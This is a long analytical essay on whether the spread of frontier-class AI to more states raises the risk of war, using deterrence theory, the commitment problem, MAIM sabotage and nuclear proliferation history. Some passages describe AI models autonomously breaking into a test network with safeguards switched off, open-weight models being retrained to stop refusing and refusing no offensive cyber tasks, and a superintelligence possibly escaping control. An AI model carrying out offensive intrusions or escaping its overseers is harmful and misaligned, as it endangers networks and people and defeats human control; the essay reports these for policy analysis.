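Deterrence by punishment works only if the victim can identify the attacker, but a strong defence also works against unknown attackers. Waltz calls a world in which all states have unassailable defences the "defensive ideal". AI brings that ideal somewhat closer in computing, because a model that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner.

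On 22 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Programmers usually look for flaws by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can miss an input that triggers a flaw, whereas a mathematical proof covers every input within stated limits. Smith notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that such proofs had long been too expensive for almost everyone. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, while producing the proofs, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

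EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees cover only the entry points of 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of chip running Linux. Within those limits the software will exit without a crash or memory error, but an intruder with a stolen password could still get in.

Ordinary software repairs have also sped up. Techzine reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier model had found in version 148. Mozilla has paid engineers who can act on such findings, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*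 reports that by 22 May 2026 Anthropic's wider search with the model had produced 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed about 91 per cent of them. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports and made 97 fixes, about 6 per cent of the number reported. By November, Anthropic (2026) had found that many of its reports were duplicates.

Better defences would make it harder for a stronger neighbour to coerce a weaker state. A threat to black out the capital has little effect if the grid would probably survive the attack. But this is only partly an argument for more holders, because any country can install a repaired version of an open-source library, even without a frontier-class model. Having its own model helps a country most with military networks and other systems that its government would not show to a foreign company. Old equipment in power stations may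 stay vulnerable in either case, because operators cannot easily replace it or shut it down for repairs.

If several states have similar models, Fearon expects both attack and defence to improve but cannot tell which will improve more. He sees a possible benefit for peace, because commanders who suspect that hackers have penetrated their systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation, which may discourage them from starting one. But if only one side can find all the intruders in its own networks while disabling its enemy's networks, it may become more willing to attack.

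### Deterring with a secret

Unlike a defence, which can work in secret, a threat must be known to deter. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) observe that cyber weapons rely largely on flaws the target does not know about. A state that demonstrates such a weapon shows its rival what to repair, but if it keeps the weapon secret, the rival does not know there is anything to fear. Nuclear states face this dilemma to a lesser degree, because a test explosion shows what a bomb can do without making the next one useless.

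States still sometimes reveal secret capabilities. *Conceal or Reveal?*, a study of Cold War submarine hunting, finds that whether they do depends on how unusual the capability is and how strongly the adversary is likely to respond. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center proposes that a state deliberately reveal one cyber tactic, giving up its future use to make other threats believable. A state with hundreds of such tactics would lose little by doing this, but a state with three would lose a third of them. Waltz's claim that small forces are enough therefore applies poorly to cyber weapons.

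AI may make cyber weapons more useful for deterrence. A rival can fix a software flaw once it is revealed, but a state whose model finds new flaws quickly loses less by revealing one, and the model's general ability to find flaws can serve as the deterrent. A government could demonstrate that ability on a test network, much as it might hold a military exercise. But a rival would still not know whether its own power grid was vulnerable, and if it had a similar model, it could search the grid for flaws first. So a new holder may become able to hurt its neighbour without becoming much better at deterring it.

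### The nuclear limit on escalation

Optimists can accept all this and still reasonably argue that AI does not have to deter war if nuclear weapons already do. On Fearon's account, a nuclear state can answer a threat to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war, whatever new tools its enemy has. The United States and China could hack each other more often and more skilfully and still have the same reason to stop short of an invasion or a strike on each other's cities. Governments have mostly shown restraint after cyberattacks, which is at least consistent with this argument.

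However, the limit is high. Mueller thinks there must be some level below which a limited or ambiguous attack carries little risk of a nuclear response, and neither side may know in advance where that level is. Secret intrusions could also weaken the limit. If one side has secretly found a way to disrupt the other's nuclear command system, it may press harder in a crisis because it thinks it has the advantage, while its rival, unaware of the intrusion, sees no reason to give way. Revealing the intrusion would make the real balance clear but would also let the rival repair the system.

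Zatsepina (2026) argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that Waltz's logic does not extend to AI in nuclear decision-making under current conditions. AI might help leaders interpret an opponent's moves, but only with transparent systems, agreed procedures and mutual trust. Russia and Western states also mean different things by deterrence, so their systems could interpret the same signal differently. The paper is conceptual and has no evidence about how Russia actually uses AI in nuclear decisions. The argument is a reason to keep AI out of some decisions even if the number of holders never changes.

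A larger gap in the optimists' reply is that it leaves out most states. NATO has 29 members without nuclear weapons, and the United States also extends nuclear protection to Japan, South Korea and Australia. Even if a few doubtful cases count as protected, roughly 150 of the UN's 193 members have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector. Some of the countries best placed to become holders, such as Germany and Japan, are protected, but open-weight models could make many unprotected states holders too. Egypt and Ethiopia, for example, have quarrelled for years over Ethiopia's dam on the Nile. If both became holders, neither would have a nuclear threat to restrain the other.

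## The case that the danger lies in the period of change, not the number of holders

Suppose neither Egypt nor Ethiopia has a frontier-class model yet. On the transition view, the most dangerous years would be those when one country was about to get such a model and the other could still strike first. Once both had them and understood each other's abilities, the danger would fall, even though there would be two more holders.

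This argument starts from the commitment problem, which James Fearon set out in a 1995 article. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to behave later as if it were still weak.

### A promise that nobody can enforce

Imagine states A and B both want a prize worth 1, such as control of a river. If they fought today, A would win with probability 0.8. B is acquiring a capability that will cut A's chance to 0.5. War does 0.1 worth of damage to each side whenever it happens, so A can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting now.

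If A waits, the two will bargain after the shift. B could then expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a war, so it will concede at most 0.6. A can expect 0.7 from a war now, so it attacks. B can expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from that war, so it would gladly promise A three-quarters of the prize for ever. But once B was stronger, it would have no reason to keep the promise, and A knows this.

In general, A does better by attacking when

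chance of winning now − chance of winning later > A's cost of war + B's cost of war

Here the shift is 0.3 and the combined costs are 0.2. A would wait if the new capability cut its chance only to 0.65, making the shift 0.15, or if war cost each side 0.2, making the combined costs 0.4. Optimists can accept this because they think nuclear weapons make war so costly that hardly any shift could exceed the cost. The number of other holders is not part of the condition.

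The example assumes that B cannot compensate A beforehand. If B could hand over 0.1 at once, A would do as well by waiting as by fighting. B could give up to 0.3 without doing worse than in a war, since it would get 0.4 in peace and 0.1 from war. B would have to hand over something A can keep, such as money or land. If B offers to halt its programme instead, A has to be able to check that it stays halted.

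Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how states might bind themselves by attaching a security processor to each advanced AI chip, which would let rivals verify what the chip had done and restrict what it could do. Inspectors would check for tampering in the factories by examining perhaps one device in 1,000 in great detail, giving them a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of a batch of 1,000 fakes. But they acknowledge that a single compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model, and the inspectors would have only one chance in 1,000 of examining that device. The scheme could therefore do more to support a promise not to train a much stronger model, which takes many chips, than a promise not to copy an existing one.

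### Ambiguity, belief and speed

Three essays in the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, which the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned, disagree about what makes such a period dangerous. The political scientist Sarah Kreps blames ambiguity. In her "pre-AGI zone", governments do not know what their rivals' models can do or how their rivals plan to use them. Governments that cannot tell a defensive step from an offensive one tend to assume the worst, and Kreps thinks this helps explain the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Progress in AI lies in private code and data, and she expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, so the uncertainty could last a long time. She thinks a faster advance would be safer if governments could follow it through test results and the scale of training. She also hopes that mature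 AI could help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new sanction.

The worked example supports only part of this argument. If the true shift is 0.1, attacking is not worthwhile, but a government with poor information might estimate the shift at 0.3 and attack. Better information would prevent that war. But if the true shift is 0.3, the government might underestimate it at 0.1 and hold back, and better information would then cause a war. Openness helps when the truth is reassuring. In 1961 American satellites showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Washington had feared. This calmed the Americans but exposed Soviet weakness, which many historians count among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next year.

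A state might attack merely because it expects a decisive jump in AI, as Pruet and colleagues pointed out. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, likewise thinks that what leaders believe about AI matters more than how fast it advances. He therefore advises whichever country leads in AI not to exaggerate the military value of its lead. He admits that governments have little control over such exaggeration, because AI companies attract investment by making large claims.

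Mueller is not especially alarmed. He argues that AI would cause a war only if it made leaders more interested in using force and deterrence then failed, which it seldom does between major powers. He also points out that China may be content to let American companies develop powerful AI first and then copy them. A government has little reason to bomb a laboratory whose research it is stealing. Diffusion may therefore make war between the leading state and its closest rival less likely, because copying keeps the gap between them small. But copying could also open a gap between two neighbours if only one of them gets the model.

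Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, argues instead that the speed of AI progress is itself the danger. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks companies and governments racing each other neglect safety and security. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and set up ways to communicate, but AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months. Brundage fears a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other faster than people can intervene, as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. He also fears that a state will strike because it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, and faster AI progress would give that state less time to find out whether it is right.

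Part of the disagreement is about the total risk, which depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and how dangerous each year is. Cutting the period from ten years to five would reduce the risk only if the danger per year less than doubled, and neither author estimates how much it would rise. The commitment problem gives Brundage some support, because a fall of 0.3 in A's chances within a year is harder to compensate for than the same fall over ten years, during which A and B could adjust their terms repeatedly. Kreps could reply that she wants progress to be visible as well as fast. But Brundage expects outsiders to know roughly how much computing power a rival has without knowing how it is used, and a race would give governments more reason to hide that use.

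Both essays treat the transition as temporary. But if newer AI models make older ones obsolete, as happened with battleships but not with nuclear warheads, and new models reach different states at different times, two rivals could pass from one transition straight into another. The transition view would then predict almost the same thing as the pessimists' view.

### The record of preventive attack

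Governments have often considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme but have seldom done so. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann describes how President Kennedy considered stopping China's programme in the early 1960s. The options included small nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. American officials decided against an attack, partly because of the likely military consequences, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

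The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities during a border crisis in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test. These deliberations suggest that a new nuclear state remains at risk until it can reliably retaliate, although Waltz wrote that preventive strikes on states that might already have nuclear weapons were hard to imagine. China could not reliably retaliate until the early 1980s, so the transition can last well over a decade for nuclear weapons.

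Israel did attack nuclear facilities twice. In 1981 it bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. In 2007 it destroyed a reactor in Syria after President George W. Bush had declined to do so, expecting "severe blowback". Each country's nuclear programme depended on the facility that Israel attacked. In the 1980s, according to Fuhrmann, India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant and then called it off at the last minute. He thinks such a raid might well have led to war.

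*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked another state's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. A history of violent conflict between the two states was a strong predictor. Its estimated coefficient in the statistical model was 2.845, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.9 to 4.8, so it is fairly clear that the effect is positive, but its size is uncertain. A later reproduction with the same data and code got the same result. For AI, this suggests that preventive attacks are most likely between old enemies.

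In a 2009 version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter states from attacking. This is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's own cases. The likely military consequences helped to restrain the United States over China, and again over North Korea in 1994, while Indian officials feared condemnation. The discrepancy may arise because the study counted serious consideration of an attack together with actual attacks. Such concerns may do little to stop a government from drawing up plans but still stop it from carrying them out.

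In January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. Fuhrmann's survey also lists American strikes on Iraqi facilities in 1993 and, with Britain, in 1998, which would make four unless those are treated as part of the Gulf War's aftermath. Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran less likely than the news coverage implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes twice in 2024, and in June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. This fits their finding that such attacks are more likely after earlier violence between the states, though it is only one case.

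The bombing did not settle the matter, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war. Ward (2026), in *Trump says US carrying out major combat operations in Iran*, reported that it followed repeated warnings of new strikes if Iran continued its nuclear and missile programmes. The stated aims were broader, according to *Trump objectives in Iran near completion, terrorist nation bully no longer*, a page from the US Air Force's Air University: to destroy Iran's offensive missiles, missile production, navy and other security infrastructure, and to make sure it never had nuclear weapons. The Center for Israel Education (2026) notes that President Trump did not name regime change as a goal but urged Iranians to rise up and change their government.

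Prevention was therefore one of several declared purposes, so the war is not a clean example of the commitment problem. Declared purposes are also imperfect evidence of motives. DW's *Donald Trump's Iran objectives* (2026) reports that Israel called its strikes "preemptive", which normally implies an imminent enemy attack. The word matters legally because, as Mueller notes, a preemptive war may be lawful, while a preventive one usually is not.

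Even so, a preventive strike can prolong a transition, as the war shows. The June 2025 bombing may have weakened Iran's programme, but within nine months the attackers were citing it as a reason for war. According to a Belfer Center brief, strikes can drive a programme into secrecy and give outsiders a false sense of security. The rival would then know less about the programme than before the attack, which is the condition Kreps fears.

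None of the nine present nuclear-armed states suffered a military strike on its programme before it got the bomb. This doesn't show that most transitions pass peacefully, because an attack may be the reason a state is not among the nine. Counts of air raids also miss covert prevention. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that at least four countries had captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national nuclear programmes. In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Doreen Horschig counted preventive attacks from 1942 to 2023 and found an overall increase.

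The risk may be greatest between unequal states. *Unfair Fights*, a statistical study of states whose rivals were pursuing nuclear weapons, finds that preventive conflict is most likely when a dominant power faces a weak but rising state. It also finds that rising states that draw level with their rivals, long a standard worry about great powers, are not especially dangerous. If the pattern holds for AI, a preventive attack may be less likely in the contest between the United States and China than when a small country with a strong, hostile neighbour acquires a powerful model. The spread of AI would create more pairs of this second kind.

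AI could also make it harder to tell when a state is moving towards a nuclear weapon. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race between tools that help states hide a weapons programme and tools that help others detect it. Detection starts well ahead, with a score of 50 against 20. They assume that concealment then improves steadily as commercial AI advances, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis. As a result, it becomes increasingly uncertain which states are close to a bomb. The scores are invented for illustration, but the mechanism is plausible, so AI might lead to preventive attacks on nuclear programmes even if no state ever attacked another's AI.

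### Deterring AI projects with sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that the temptation to strike first could be a source of stability. They reason that if a state tried to build superintelligence, or AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, its rivals would have reason to fear both failure, since the AI might escape control, and success, since the state might dominate them. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expected this would not attempt it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and say it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

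The sabotage could escalate in steps. A rival would first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. It could then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, missile strikes and, at the extreme, threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not escape these attacks by burying its data centres, because they would take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, place data centres far from cities and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

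In the worked example, a reliable way to cancel the shift would remove A's reason for going to war but give it a reason to act more often. War is worthwhile for A only if the shift exceeds 0.2. If sabotage always worked and set A back 0.01, a shift of 0.03 would justify it. MAIM might therefore replace a few wars with many smaller attacks, each with some chance of escalating.

More holders would strain MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues say a state can expect to lose its project if any rival considers the risk unacceptable. If each rival has an independent 2 per cent chance a year of reaching that conclusion by mistake, the yearly chance of a mistaken attack is 2 per cent with one rival and about 15 per cent with eight. Rivals might also fail to act, each leaving the attack and the risk of retaliation to the others. The proposal partly accounts for these problems by requiring that only rational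 governments have destabilising AI, and it combines deterrence with strict controls on chips and on the theft of models. It is therefore designed for a world in which governments have already limited the spread of AI.

Copying weakens MAIM further, because sabotage is no better than bombing at reaching every copy of a finished model. MAIM might slow the creation of the next frontier model, but it would do little to stop the current one from spreading. A state that downloads an open-weight model may have no large training project to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues list stealing a rival's model, along with covert sabotage, among the early steps of escalation, and a state that stole one could become a holder itself.

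Secrecy creates another difficulty. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and Hendrycks and colleagues think this would help disguise sabotage and limit the diplomatic damage. They also want every state to know that its rivals are ready to act. These aims are compatible when there are only two superpowers, because a victim that suspects sabotage can guess who did it. With nine holders, a government whose training run failed would be in the same position as state A after its blackout, but with eight suspects.

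Some critics would rather not rely on such threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in its place. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whatever the pace of progress. These measures would not stop a rival from pulling ahead, so they leave the commitment problem unsolved, but resilience measures such as a spare data centre would help after an attack even if nobody learned who carried it out.

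## How many states can field frontier-class AI

Pessimists, optimists and adherents of the transition view all assume that more states will field frontier-class AI, but they disagree about the consequences. The best closed models now come from American companies and the best open-weight ones from China, so most governments would have to get a model from abroad, which open-weight releases have made easy. To field frontier-class AI, a state also needs enough computing power to run the model at scale, people and institutions that can use it, and access that no foreign supplier can cut off.

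A state can have skilled people and a powerful model and still depend on a foreign company. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a government has already downloaded, but the government has to supply its own machines and experts.

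### How far downloadable models trail

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so a government with access to such models could have a longer lead.

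The lag in hacking seems to be longer. In October the research group Epoch AI, which collects its findings on its *Open-weight models* page, estimated that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind the frontier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, reported a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can train for tests they have seen.

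In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought they could keep such abilities from hostile users. The claim slightly overstated the evidence available at that point. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

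Even a model months behind the frontier can do damage, because many defenders take longer than that to install security fixes. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. A power company that updates its software once a year would be exposed for much longer than a Firefox user. Safeguards offer little protection, since anyone with the weights can usually train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in one evaluation anyway.

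### What the best closed models can do to a network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes the institute's hardest test so far, a simulated office network for an invented company. AISI spent five months building and securing the network with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike in earlier tests, it did not plant a weak route for models to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

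*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, less than a cruise missile. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

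The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration error also initially gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, roughly what an intruder with a foothold but no passwords would have. The network was smaller than most companies' networks, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. The test therefore provides little evidence on whether a model could stay hidden or cause lasting damage.

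It is even weaker evidence about power grids, because Zero Energy has no industrial equipment. In April Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, an AISI test focused on industrial systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network rather than in the industrial systems. The security company Irregular has tested models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the hardest group.

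The lags give a rough idea of when anyone might be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. The dates below are inferred by adding each lag to 17 November 2026, when OpenAI published the model's safety documentation.

| Measure of the lag | Lag | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | 93 days | Mid-February 2027 |
| Cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4–7 months | Mid-March to mid-June 2027 |
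| Cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Mid-May to mid-June 2027 |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | Mid-July to mid-September 2027 |

The cyber estimates deserve the most weight, and they suggest the spring or early summer of 2027. The date could be sooner, because GPT-6 Astra passed the same test and came out earlier. It could also be later, because open-weight models may not match the big jumps that closed models made in April. AISI warned in July that its measured lag did not predict whether they would, and Epoch's October estimate reaches back only to about that time. Developers might also keep their best hacking models private.

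### Chips and copying

Running one copy of a model takes relatively little hardware. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fit in the memory of sixteen Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Computing power matters more for running many copies at once, and most of all for training a new frontier model.

China has difficulty at this larger scale. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centres in China. They counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much electricity the buildings could use, then combined that with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They estimated the site's capacity as equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest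 AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This comparison covers single sites, but the national gap is similar. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

A small state needs far less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of the site at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 for the equivalent of one H100. At that rate, the capacity to run one copy of Ergo would cost about $1.3 million. A site one-hundredth the size of Horinger could run about fifty copies. Almost any government could pay for such a site, though it would still have to find a seller.

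Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. According to the South China Morning Post, as relayed by the Russian-language site ServerNews, remote access gives China the equivalent of about a million H100s this year, or twelve Horingers, and will give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027. These figures are uncertain because cloud companies do not publish what they rent to Chinese customers, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* pointed out in May. At the time, American rules did not limit such rentals, even for chips more advanced than the H100.

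A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Exporters now need a licence for advanced AI chips destined for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule could also slow the spread of powerful AI to other countries, because they rely on Chinese developers for the best open-weight models. The Business Times (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. Its downloadable models would then fall further behind the frontier between releases.

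Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can help more states catch up. A developer collects the stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to give similar ones, which can copy much of the behaviour without access to the parameters. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). It is unclear how much distillation has helped. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites an American official who said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with the Chinese companies who called it one factor among several. American companies can close suspicious accounts, which may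 lengthen the lag, but they cannot recall what others have already copied. A third country can also benefit by downloading the resulting model, without distilling anything itself.

### Which states could become holders

The evidence on military use outside the United States and China is thin, and much of it concerns purchases and trials. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use models from the Paris company Mistral on French-controlled machines. France could run Kimi or Ergo on the same hardware if it wanted a stronger model. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes tests of frontier models in the government's cyber defence. The clearest example of a military borrowing a foreign model comes from China, where researchers linked to the army adapted a model from the American company Meta to gather and process intelligence, according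 to a 2024 Reuters report. The report did not establish that any unit had used the result in operations.

National AI programmes are a poor guide to which states will become holders. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how a Swiss public consortium trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released everything, including the data. The largest version had 70 billion parameters when it came out in 2025, about a sixteenth as many as Ergo. Switzerland could get a much more capable model by downloading one.

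The Gulf states have money and are acquiring chips, but on American terms. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting conditions. By Cottier and Bye's conversion, that would give each company slightly more computing power than Horinger. Washington could still refuse later licences, and the Gulf states have no obvious replacement for American chips. Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad.

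Skilled people may be a tighter limit than chips. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a network without an expert's guidance, but a government still needs people to choose targets, keep the operation hidden and judge how the victim will react. States with established hacking services have such people. In January 2017 American intelligence chiefs told the Senate that more than 30 states were developing offensive cyber capabilities. The number of holders also depends on what counts as frontier-class. If running a model a few months behind the best were enough, and 30 states did so, there would be 435 pairs of holders. If a holder had to have a domestic company at the frontier, there would be two holders and one pair.

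For hacking, the larger count seems closer to the number of states that will have capable AI, though neither count is a forecast. Britain, France, Israel and Russia are probably among the most likely new holders. India, South Korea and Japan also have the necessary people and industries. Iran and North Korea have experienced hackers and determined enemies. American export controls stop them from buying the best chips openly, but a few smuggled servers would be enough to run a downloaded model.

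This list is less alarming than one might expect from 435 pairs. Iran and Israel could already attack each other's networks, so better AI would worsen an existing danger rather than create a new one. AI is more likely to create a new pair of states able to attack each other where one of them lacks a hacking service and AI makes up for it, as it might for Ethiopia. But such a state would also be the least able to use the model well. The number of states with frontier-class AI may therefore grow much faster than the number of these new pairs, at least until models need fewer people to support their use.

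### A forecast from 1963

Predictions of this kind have failed before. In February 1963 a US Defense Department memorandum named eight countries that would probably be able to make nuclear weapons within ten years: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. By 1973 only China and Israel had built them. India tested a device in 1974, and the other five never built any. The memorandum left out Pakistan and North Korea, which have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa, which built six bombs and later dismantled them.

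The memorandum was a reasonable estimate of which states were able to build a bomb. Canada, Japan and West Germany had the industry and the scientists, but their governments chose not to build one. American protection made a bomb less necessary for them, and the United States pressed other partners, including Taiwan and South Korea, to give up their programmes. From 1968 the Non-Proliferation Treaty let governments renounce the bomb together and accept inspections that reassured their neighbours. Inspectors could look for enriched uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and usually take large, distinctive plants to produce.

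The restraints that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons are weak or missing for AI. No comparable treaty limits who may have a frontier-class model, and models, unlike plutonium, are easy to copy. Chips are the closest thing to a scarce material, but hospitals and banks also buy them, so a purchase is weak evidence of a government's intentions. Starting a bomb programme also required leaders to make a large and risky decision, which gave allies time to talk them out of it. An intelligence service could download a model in a few hours, perhaps without the head of government's approval.

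The supply of new open-weight models depends on a few companies, and their governments could stop them from releasing more. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Even if the US and Chinese governments both stopped new releases, the copies already in circulation would remain. States that relied on them would drop out of the frontier class as closed models improved, perhaps within a year, but they could still attack unpatched networks.

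## What happened when nuclear weapons reached new pairs of states

By 2010 there had been 44 pairs of states in which both sides had nuclear weapons at the same time, and most of them had little to fight about. In *No paradox here*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) scored each pair from 0 to 6 for each year, based on whether the two threatened or used force and how many people died in battle. Twenty-five of the 44, including Britain and France, scored zero throughout. By these scores, five pairs produced roughly 85 per cent of the conflict: India and Pakistan, the United States and China, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), the United States and Pakistan, and the Soviet Union and China. India and Pakistan alone produced more than a quarter.

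The evidence on how nuclear weapons affect relations between states therefore comes mainly from a few rivalries. Scholars studying the same wars disagree mainly because they compare those rivalries with different things.

### Wars between two holders

Statistical studies in this field mostly count pair-years, each covering one pair of states in one year. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that when both states have nuclear weapons, they appeared to be about 2.7 million times less likely to fight. It also found that disputes and wars are more likely when only one state has nuclear weapons. Optimists about proliferation could cite the first finding, and pessimists the second.

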